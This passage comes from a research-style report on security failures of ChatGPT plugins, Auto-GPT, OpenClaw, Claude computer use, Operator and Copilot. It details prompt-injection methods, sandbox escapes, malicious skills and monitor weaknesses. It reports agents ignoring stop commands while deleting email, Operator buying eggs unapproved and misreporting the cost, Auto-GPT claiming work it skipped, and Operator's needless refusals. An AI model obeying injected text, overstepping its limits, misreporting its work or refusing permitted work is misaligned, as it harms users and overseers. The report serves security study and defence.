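| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's computer | 2 |

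The counts refer to plugins that could have caused harm, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the paper, bugs, careless design or the limits of the platform might explain many of the cases.

AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, had an instruction in its own description for ChatGPT to always reply in English. When the plugin was switched on, ChatGPT replied in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The instruction was harmless, but a hostile one would have entered the context window the same way.

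The wording of a plugin's description could also determine which company got a customer's request. Lexi Shopper's description included the word "Amazon", and ChatGPT sent it shopping requests from users who hadn't asked for a third-party service. Two other plugins, Tira and Jio, both sold products from Tira's shop. When a user had both turned on and asked for Tira by name, ChatGPT chose Jio, the third party. Iqbal and colleagues consider this a hard problem for any platform where software chooses services based on descriptions in ordinary language.

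The two plugins in the last row managed remote servers. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their passwords or private keys, and AutoInfra1 asked them to add its key to their server's list of trusted keys. Either developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could then have logged in to the servers.

### Sign-in flaws

In the summer of 2023, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, found three errors in how ChatGPT and its plugins used OAuth. These new failures were unrelated to how a model reads text.

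The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT installed a plugin after receiving a code that confirmed the user's approval, and it accepted this code from a link. An attacker could create a plugin, obtain a code for it and send a victim a link containing the code. If the victim clicked the link while logged in, ChatGPT installed the plugin without asking, and the plugin could then receive what the victim typed.

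The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that many developers used to build plugins. According to SC Media, it gave access to anyone who supplied a user's ID, which an attacker could work out from the user's email address. Through a plugin called AskTheCode, the attacker could then read the victim's private code on GitHub without the victim clicking on anything.

The third affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. These plugins did not check where a user's sign-in credentials were being sent, so an attacker could use a doctored link to steal them.

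Salt Labs reported the flaws to OpenAI in July and to the plugin developers in September, and published them on 13 March 2024. Salt Security (2024) said that the vendors had fixed everything quickly and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws, while SecurityWeek reported only that the patches came in the months after the reports. Websites had errors of this kind long before language models, and the well-known remedy is to check who is making a request and where the response will go. Plugins created more places where a developer could forget these checks, and a missed check could expose private conversations and code.

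### Browse with Bing

On 3 July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature, by then called Browse with Bing, over copyright concerns, less than two months after paying subscribers began to receive it. Users had discovered that ChatGPT would print the full text of paywalled news articles. OpenAI admitted in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the browser might "inadvertently fulfill" a request for a page's full text, and said publicly that it wanted to do right by content owners.

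The user received the article they asked for and the publisher bore the loss, with no injection and no attacker in the usual sense, so the case falls outside the seven classes of failure. OpenAI treated it as more urgent than the image leak that Rehberger had reported in April, which still worked when the browser went offline.

Microsoft already had a guard against this. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* quotes the head of Bing, who had said on Twitter about a week earlier that Bing Chat kept paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had flagged it, and that he would suggest OpenAI check its own product. OpenAI's browser used Bing's search service, and OpenAI had said in March that the browser inherited Microsoft's work on reliable sources and safe search, but it evidently did not inherit the paywall guard.

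Browsing returned on 27 September and left its test phase on 17 October. According to CMSWire, the updates included identifying ChatGPT to the sites it visited and obeying robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. OpenAI had already listed both as features of the browser in March, so it is unclear what OpenAI changed to keep paywalled text out of answers.

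### Code Interpreter

OpenAI began releasing Code Interpreter to paying subscribers on 6 July 2023. It let ChatGPT write and run programs, often on files the user had uploaded. In the March announcement, OpenAI had named unintended side effects of the generated code as the main danger. It therefore ran the code behind a firewall with no internet access and capped each session's resources, accepting that this made the tool less useful.

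The firewall restricted the programs but not the model. ChatGPT read what a program printed and could then include that text in a reply containing an image. Any uploaded file content that reached the conversation was therefore exposed to the image leak while it remained open. Rehberger listed Code Interpreter among the features that had raised the risk.

TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* describes a flaw in the sandbox that Check Point Research found and OpenAI patched on 20 February 2026. The flaw involved DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address. Looking up a name reveals it to the server responsible for that name, so code that cannot open a web page can still send out data by including it in a name and looking that name up. A prompt injection could start the process, and nothing in the chat would alert the user.

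### The end of plugins

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, and took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. According to a forum notice, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, but could continue existing conversations until 9 April.

OpenAI said that users and builders had taken up GPTs, as quoted by KnowTechie. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that plugins lacked "product market fit", in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down, according to Gizmodo. Security was not part of either explanation. GPTs could call outside services through "actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins, and Salt Security warned that they carried similar risks. In October 2026 OpenAI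 stopped some business customers from creating new GPTs and, in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, directed them to a newer feature, also called plugins.

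## What went wrong when models ran in unattended loops?

ChatGPT with plugins handled one request at a time, then waited for the user. On 30 March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that removed this wait. The user gave it a goal, and it kept prompting GPT-4 for the next step until the model's output marked the goal as reached or the user stopped it. Almost three years later, the open-source assistant OpenClaw ran much stronger models in a similar loop, and people connected it to their real email accounts.

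### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Auto-GPT is a wrapper, meaning outside software that puts a model in a loop or gives it tools the model's developer did not supply. Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes how it worked that June. The program expanded the user's request into a description of an agent, with rules and goals, and sent this to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The model had to reply in a fixed format, with its reasoning and a single command in separate parts. Auto-GPT offered 20 commands by default, including commands to search the web, read a page, write and delete files, run Python code and start another agent. The model's reasoning and each command's result stayed in the conversation.

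In its default mode, Auto-GPT showed the user each command and waited for approval. The user could also approve several commands in advance or turn on "continuous mode", in which the program carried out whatever the model proposed.

BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, a second wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The program stored the results for later calls to look up.

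OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, so it could not have tested the model inside either program beforehand. In the closest pre-release test, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, ran an early GPT-4 in a simple loop to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. After the release, any customer with access to OpenAI's models could build a different loop and attach any commands they chose.

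Positive Security, a security company, spent a week with Auto-GPT and found that it could get stuck on a simple task, repeat itself endlessly or stray from its goal. It tended to search the web whenever it met an error, even if the task didn't require it, and the results could distract it further from its plan. Every pass through the loop made a paid request to OpenAI, so an agent that made no progress still cost money, and in continuous mode the bill could grow quickly.

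Auto-GPT also acted as if it had done work that it hadn't. When the researchers instructed it to write a program and then run it, it often skipped the first step and tried to run a file that did not exist. It could also depart from the plan it displayed, even after a user had approved several commands based on that plan. Positive Security was looking for ways to attack Auto-GPT and did not measure how often these failures happened.

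In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved little else. This was deliberate misuse, and Auto-GPT was no more effective at it than at ordinary tasks.

### From a web page to a running program

That spring, VentureBeat reported Willison's warning that prompt injection could make Auto-GPT send requests to other services and run code. Positive Security carried out such an attack in June. A user asked Auto-GPT to summarise a web page. Text invisible to human visitors contained instructions to write a program and run it, and Auto-GPT did so.

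The researchers easily got GPT-4 to attempt what the page asked, but struggled to get it to do so accurately. It kept rewriting code it was supposed to copy, partly because Auto-GPT gave it a summary of the page instead of the page's text. Sometimes it changed the program to display code downloaded from the internet instead of running it. It didn't do this when the researchers used another method to run the code, so they suspected it had learned to avoid one notorious function without understanding the danger more broadly. After about a day of adjustments, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

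The attack needed the user's approval unless Auto-GPT was in continuous mode. The demonstration assumed a naive user who trusted the three-step plan on the screen and approved several commands at once. A hostile page could also change the colour of text in Auto-GPT's window, where colours marked the program's own messages. An attacker might have used this to forge a message telling the user to approve, but the researchers only managed to turn some text green.

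Auto-GPT could run inside Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. In one set-up, which the official instructions did not recommend, an attacker's code inside Docker could alter the file that controlled how Auto-GPT started, giving the attacker access to the whole computer the next time the user started it. A second flaw had a similar effect on people who ran Auto-GPT without Docker. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the second flaw 7.5 out of 10, or high severity.

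Positive Security reported its first findings on 14 June. A later update introduced the second escape, but version 0.4.3, released two weeks after the report, fixed both escapes and the colour trick. By comparison, OpenAI took eight months to start addressing ChatGPT's image leak after Rehberger reported it.

Auto-GPT's maintainers had no fix for the injection itself. Willison had proposed giving untrusted text to a second model with no tools, so that the model choosing the actions would never read it. Positive Security pointed out that this could not work for Auto-GPT, because it was designed to let the result of one command influence the next.

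### OpenClaw

Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, had over 114,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub at the end of January 2026, when it was two months old. He picked this kind of software as the most likely cause of a "Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that NASA lost in 1986 despite engineers' warnings.

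OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects a model of the user's choice to WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage or Discord, so the user can send it instructions from a phone. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the February code, found that OpenClaw could run shell commands and control a web browser. It also keeps a memory between sessions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these tools run directly on the computer in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox. Auto-GPT had been more restricted, with shell commands off by default and email available only through an added plugin.

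Agents still had some of their earlier trouble with basic tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave OpenClaw agents unrestricted shell access and encouraged them to set up their own email accounts. The agents often got stuck during setup, and people had to install software for them.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room in the context window, and her instruction was lost. The first-hand evidence is her own posts and screenshots, and Willison reproduced the main ones.

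The screenshot shows commands for moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempted deletion. The visible commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them. The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered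 whether she had missed one.

In Auto-GPT's default mode, the software held back each command until the user approved it. Yue's confirmation requirement was only a sentence in the context window, and once that sentence was gone, the agent could delete messages without asking. After the incident, the agent apologised and told her it had saved a rule to memory requiring her approval first, but that rule was also just text that the model might not follow.

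OpenClaw's maintainers changed the stop command within days. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, a copy of the release notes, lists new phrases that, sent as the entire message, make the software itself halt the agent. They include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Yue had typed both, although the notes do not mention her. Her other attempt, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the examples.

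### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that lets OpenClaw do a new kind of task. Users could install other people's skills from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Koi Security audited 2,857 of them and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 listed required software that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs.

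Bitdefender Labs found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed login credentials, TechInformed reported, though many of those may have been careless rather than hostile. All three companies sell security products. They counted the skills on offer, so their figures do not measure how many people installed a malicious one or lost anything.

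The malware was new, since Iqbal and colleagues had no proof of bad intent behind the risky ChatGPT plugins of 2023. Those plugins also ran on their developers' servers, whereas a skill has the agent's own access to files, commands and logged-in accounts. Unit 42 observed that nothing separates a skill's permissions from the agent's, so installing one can give its author complete control.

OpenClaw's developers admitted that they could not review submitted skills fast enough, according to *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer security team. They then began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal judges malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, approves the rest automatically and rescans everything daily. OpenClaw's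 announcement acknowledged that a skill can contain malicious instructions in ordinary language, which match no known virus. VirusTotal also uses a Gemini model to look for such instructions, but hostile text can mislead that model too.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Its founder, who was not part of the OpenClaw project, said that AI had written all of the site's code. The security company Wiz examined the site in January 2026 and described its findings in *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor. Sites using this kind of database normally expose such a key and rely on access rules to limit what it can open, but Moltbook had no such rules.

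Anyone could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, along with private messages and email addresses. Wiz put the number of addresses at 35,000, but its details mention more than 17,000 owners and another 29,631 people who had signed up for a new product, or more than 46,000 people in total. Perhaps many of the owners' records had no address. Some of the private messages contained OpenAI keys that agents had passed to one another, which could have let a stranger run up charges on the owners' accounts.

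The tokens would have let a stranger post as any agent but not access the computer it ran on. The ability to edit posts was more dangerous because an attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of agents to read, including any that could run commands. Wiz changed a live post as a test but did not report that anyone had planted instructions this way. Moltbook's maintainer closed the gaps one by one, finishing about three hours after Wiz's first message on 31 January.

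This was a common website error and did not depend on how any model behaved. The database also undercut Moltbook's image as a society of independent agents. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to tell whether a post came from an agent or a person.

### What stronger models changed

Auto-GPT and Yue's agent both lost track of what the user wanted. Auto-GPT tended to drift off task or repeat itself, which limited the harm it could do. Yue's agent lost one condition but did the rest of the job efficiently, repeatedly finding and clearing the remaining old messages. Unreliable models had also limited attackers in 2023, when Positive Security needed about a day to get GPT-4 to reproduce a short program without mistakes. A model that follows instructions more precisely will also follow injected ones more precisely, unless its training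 teaches it to reject them.

Because later agents performed better than Auto-GPT, people also took larger risks with them. Yue connected her real inbox because the agent had handled the test inbox well for weeks, and she later called this a "rookie mistake".

Comparing OpenClaw with Auto-GPT has limits because OpenClaw had both wider access and better models, and only a controlled test could separate their effects. Stronger models did not cause every failure of 2026 either. Atomic Stealer does the same damage whichever model the user has chosen, and Moltbook's database would have been open to strangers even if its agents had been far less capable.

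### Who could fix it

OpenClaw's maintainers often fixed their own code. NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.1* lists several fixes from early February that restricted which files and commands the agent's tools could reach. But the maintainers could not retrain the models. By July, OpenClaw (2026) supported models from OpenAI, Tencent and Meta, so if one of these companies made its model more resistant to prompt injection, only users of that model would benefit. The model developers had no control over compaction, stop commands or skills.

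The program a model runs in makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried to plant lasting hostile instructions in agents' files. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded in roughly 70% of cases in OpenClaw and in 10% or fewer in two other programs.

Willison (2026) reported that Steinberger, who wrote the OpenClaw wrapper, announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. Under that plan, neither he nor OpenAI would own it.

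Much of the protection was therefore up to the users. ThaiCERT advised them to run OpenClaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from their own), restrict its permissions and switch off remote access when they didn't need it. These steps make the assistant safer but less convenient, and they take some technical knowledge. OpenAI was able to switch off ChatGPT's browser for everyone at once in 2023, but OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so a fix protects them only after they install it.

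## What went wrong when Claude and Operator could use a computer?

Summer Yue's agent cleared out her inbox by issuing text commands, but a model can also operate a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a mouse and typing. This lets it use any program with a window and buttons, even if nobody has built a connection for it. Anthropic released this ability, called computer use, as a public test on 22 October 2024. Within days, two security researchers had planted text that made Claude wipe one test machine and hand over control of another. OpenAI released Operator with more safeguards in January 2025, but Operator spent a journalist's money without asking him.

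### Screenshots and clicks

Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, tried the feature on the day of its release. Developers had to supply the computer themselves, though Anthropic published a ready-made Linux desktop that ran in a Docker container on the developer's own machine. If a user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop, the usual loop of tool calls goes like this:

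1. The developer's software sends Claude the request, along with descriptions of three tools: one for the screen, mouse and keyboard, one for editing text files and one for running commands.
2. Claude requests a screenshot, and the software returns an image of the screen.
3. Claude works out how many pixels across and down the target lies, and outputs a click at that point.
4. The software moves the cursor, clicks, and returns another screenshot when Claude asks for one, and so on until the task is done.

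Anthropic wrote in *Developing a computer use model* that it had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to other software surprisingly fast. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. The next-best model that worked from screenshots scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70–75%.

Claude sees the screen as a series of still images, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them. It also reads other text on the screen, including advertisements, email previews and words inside pictures. For safety, Anthropic kept the model off the internet during computer-use training, but Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* noted that the public version could go online.

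### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic itself reported some of Claude's mistakes. While staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic's launch documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, lists more routine errors. Claude could click in the wrong place, fail to reach the bottom of a page or select the wrong spreadsheet cell. It sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking. Anthropic suggested telling it to take a screenshot after every step and to try again if the result was wrong.

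In the same documentation, Anthropic warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found on web pages or in images, even if they conflicted with the user's instructions. It advised developers to run Claude in a virtual machine or container with few privileges, keep login details away from it, restrict it to a list of approved websites, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences. Anthropic had also trained Claude to resist prompt injection, according to a model card passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anthropic limited Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media, partly because the US presidential election was two weeks away.

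Anthropic argued for releasing computer use early so that it could learn about the problems while the stakes were low. It had rated the model AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale, which meant that its existing safeguards were enough. Future models might need stricter safeguards, and computer use could make those models more dangerous.

### Two attacks in the first days

*Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024), published on 24 October, describes an attack that Martin carried out for the security company HiddenLayer. He asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which also contained a command to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and added a claim that the machine was for security testing, and Claude deleted the entire file system.

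Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how Rehberger, who had shown in 2023 that a web page could make ChatGPT leak an email, tried to infect the computer Claude was using. On his first try, a web page got Claude to run a command. But when he tried to have Claude download a program through the command line, it balked at the untrusted address. He then rewrote the page as a single plain request to download a "support tool" and open it. Claude clicked the link but couldn't find the downloaded file, so it searched the disk, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it. The program connected the computer to a server from which Rehberger could control it.

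In both tests, Claude refused instructions that looked like an attack but followed more innocent-looking ones that had the same effect. Anthropic had noted approvingly that Claude corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle. In Rehberger's test, the page had not explained how to find the file or make it run, and Claude completed the attack by persisting until it had done both. Neither researcher measured how often his attack succeeded, and both used test machines. Willison noted that Anthropic had warned about such attacks, but he still found it "jarring" to see how easily the attack worked.

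Anthropic later added classifiers, separate programs that scan screenshots and other tool results for likely prompt injections. Anthropic's newer documentation, *Computer use tool*, still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

### Was it prompt injection?

The security writer Daniel Miessler at first doubted that Rehberger had demonstrated prompt injection. As he recounted in Unsupervised Learning's *UL NO. 456* (2024), the page contained an instruction to run a program, and Claude was built to follow instructions. He argued that an agent that eats poison because somebody told it to has obeyed a dangerous order, which is not injection.

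Miessler changed his mind after considering the user's request. Rehberger had told Claude only to load the page. Someone who asks for that expects ordinary browsing, so downloading and running a program went against the user's intent. Miessler then rewrote his definition of prompt injection to require that the input trick an AI into violating intent or expectation, with a bad outcome.

Under this definition, whether a page is an attack depends on the user's request. Martin's test is a harder case than Rehberger's because his user did ask Claude to follow the document's instructions. It still counts as an attack, since someone who asks for help setting up software doesn't expect to lose every file. But a defence that ignored all instructions in documents would also have blocked the legitimate setup. To stop only the attack, a system has to judge which of the document's instructions the user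 would have wanted, and Claude judged wrongly.

### OpenAI's delay

In early January 2025, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's own agent, according to an update to The Decoder's November article, *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent in control of a computer encounters more hostile content and can do more damage once hijacked. According to the same report, relayed in Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, Anthropic's "laissez faire" release had surprised some OpenAI staff.

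In a post on X quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba accused Anthropic of releasing a computer-using agent "without any safety mitigations". He added that he could only imagine the negative reactions if OpenAI had done the same.

Taken literally, the accusation was wrong, because Anthropic had trained Claude against injections, restricted some activities and published precautions. But most of those precautions were advice, and it was up to developers to have someone approve purchases or to keep Claude away from bank logins. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, defended the release with Anthropic's own argument that it would teach people what to expect while the worst outcomes were still fairly mild.

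The two products also had different users. Claude computer use was for developers, who had to set up a machine for it. *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) described OpenAI's agent as much more of a finished product. Operator launched on 23 January for subscribers paying $200 a month, and worked in a Chrome browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could not expect these users to build their own safeguards.

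### How Operator did in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI first tested a version of Operator without safeguards internally, then gave access to outside testers in twenty countries. It advised these testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so some built mock websites and emails for their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst real risks.

This version also made the 13 errors in the trial of 100 everyday tasks, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. Five of the errors were irreversible or possibly severe, and two of those were bulk removals of email labels. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it did not explain the calculation. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake.

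OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for approval before risky actions, using 607 tasks in 20 categories such as sending email or making a purchase. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that required it. If each miss were independent, a user whose tasks included ten such actions would have about a 57% chance of at least one skipped request. Most skipped requests would do no harm, because the user would have wanted the action.

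OpenAI added two protections that did not depend on Operator asking at the right moment. It trained the model to refuse some high-risk tasks, including bank transfers, and Operator refused 94% of them in a test with artificial examples. On sensitive sites such as email, "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This caution made Operator less useful. On a standard set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

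OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of its model. Without defences, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and the final model's figure was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which another safeguard caught. These figures don't estimate the risk on an ordinary website, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already worked. They also don't show how the final model would do against an attacker who studied it and wrote new attacks.

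### When most alarms are false

That other safeguard was a monitor, a second model that watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a suspected injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 attempted attacks from its red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 99% of them, missing one borderline case that had not fooled Operator. About 90% of its alarms on that test were real. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it raised 46 alarms, a rate of about 0.34%.

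The precision figure depends on how common attacks are, and a test set built from red-teaming has far more of them than normal browsing. Nobody has published the real rate, but if one screen in 100,000 carried an attack, 10 million screens would include 100 attacks. The monitor would catch 99 of them and raise about 33,570 false alarms, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

If attacks were a hundred times more common, at one screen in 1,000, about 23% of alarms would be real with the same monitor accuracy.

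False alarms would also be frequent enough for users to notice. If they occurred independently, a task of 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one. Three days after the launch, Willison added a screenshot shared by Miles Brundage, in which Operator had paused over a harmless caption on a meme website that included an offer to assist with any request. The user had to mark the screen safe before Operator would continue. People who see many such warnings may start dismissing them without reading, including real ones, which look much the same.

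After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor within a day, raising its recall from 79% to 99%. Before the update, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks, so the 99% applies to kinds of attack that OpenAI already knew about.

### Unapproved eggs

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery services so that it could search them. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart, a delivery service, while Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

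Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for approval. Priority delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported the cost as $19.68. Fowler thought it had probably missed fees that Instacart's checkout page partly hid. In another task, Operator overlooked a minus sign and reported that an internet plan cost $13, when it actually cost $13 less than Fowler's current one.

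OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was introducing stricter confirmation requirements. Misses like this purchase are to be expected with a 92% confirmation rate. Watch mode evidently did not apply to Instacart, since Operator carried on after Fowler walked away. On launch day, Willison had recommended letting Operator reach the checkout before giving it any payment details. But Fowler's card was already saved in his account, so Operator could spend money as soon as he logged in.

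### Leaking data by typing

Rehberger paid for a month of Operator to test its defences and found that it often asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes a web page he built that sent whatever was typed into it to his server immediately. He then planted instructions in a GitHub issue, which strangers can post on most projects, and had Operator look at the issue while it was logged in to other sites.

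Operator opened the account settings on Hacker News, copied the private email address of Rehberger's test account and typed it into his page. A version using Booking.com revealed an address and phone number. The websites received requests from a logged-in browser and had no flaw of their own. Rehberger suggested that agents might need to identify themselves so that sites could keep them away from sensitive pages.

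Willison (2025) points out in *ChatGPT Operator* that Operator's confirmations did not cover forms that send data without a submit button. OpenAI's confirmation rule for plugins had left a similar gap in 2023.

Operator's defences stopped some of Rehberger's other attacks. When he tried to make it change account details by clicking an "Update" button, it almost always asked first. It once changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not reproduce that. His attempts also triggered the monitor. OpenAI had said it could add new attacks to the monitor within hours, but when he returned a few days later, his attacks often worked at first. He had been refining them in the meantime, so OpenAI may still have updated the monitor.

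Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing his post in February 2025. The demonstrations worked fairly reliably until about a week before publication and then stopped, which suggests OpenAI fixed the problem within roughly two weeks. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed. He still advised against giving Operator access to a main email account.

### The o3 version and ChatGPT agent

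On 23 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at greater length. Operator now asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that required it, and in all of the test's financial transactions, a category that includes purchases like Fowler's eggs. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%. Susceptibility on the 31 injection scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, or about one scenario. OpenAI did not change the monitor, which it called the primary layer of defence.

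ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It combined Operator's visual browser with a text browser, a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested uses such as briefing users on meetings in their calendars and buying ingredients for a meal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools at once.

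The system card compares the new agent with both versions of Operator. Higher figures are better:

| Test | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on screen | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Did not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asked for confirmation when required | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

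ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it did worse than the o3 version of Operator in both tests of data theft. In the harder test, which resembled Rehberger's Hacker News attack, it failed a third of the time. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version. The injection tests covered the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it, so they do not measure how often a real attack would have succeeded.

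OpenAI compensated by restricting access. It disabled ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that an attacker could not steal stored information about the user, and it kept watch mode for sensitive sites. The command line could download only images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI said it might revisit all three restrictions later.

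## What went wrong when models were connected to private data, memory and shared tool protocols?

ChatGPT agent launched without access to memory, but other products already combined stored private data with text from outsiders. By mid-2025 a single assistant could search a company's mailbox, remember a user for months and call tools from a dozen suppliers. That June, Aim Security disclosed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, even if the recipient never opened it.

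### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a condition for this kind of theft. An agent is exposed when it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

An outsider can steal data through a model that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A single email tool can supply all three conditions, since it reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. The untrusted content carries the outsider's instructions. If the model can't send data out, an attacker can still distort its answers but gets nothing back. These conditions apply only to theft, and Martin's attack on Claude, which wiped a test machine, didn't need a way to send data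 out.

An agent with access to both private data and the web may still resist a particular attack. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with a web tool and a knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional company project. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post that contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and send it out in a web address. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of its variants against xAI's Grok 4 and in none against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not always more resistant. Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), leaked the secret in 10.1% of cases, while gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion, leaked it in 1.0%. The study tried each variant only once and used known techniques, so a score of zero doesn't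 show that a model would withstand an attack written specifically for it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a question by searching the company's emails, documents and chats and putting the best matches into the context window. Aim Security called its attack on this system EchoLeak. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if meant for the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected text.
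2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related work matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
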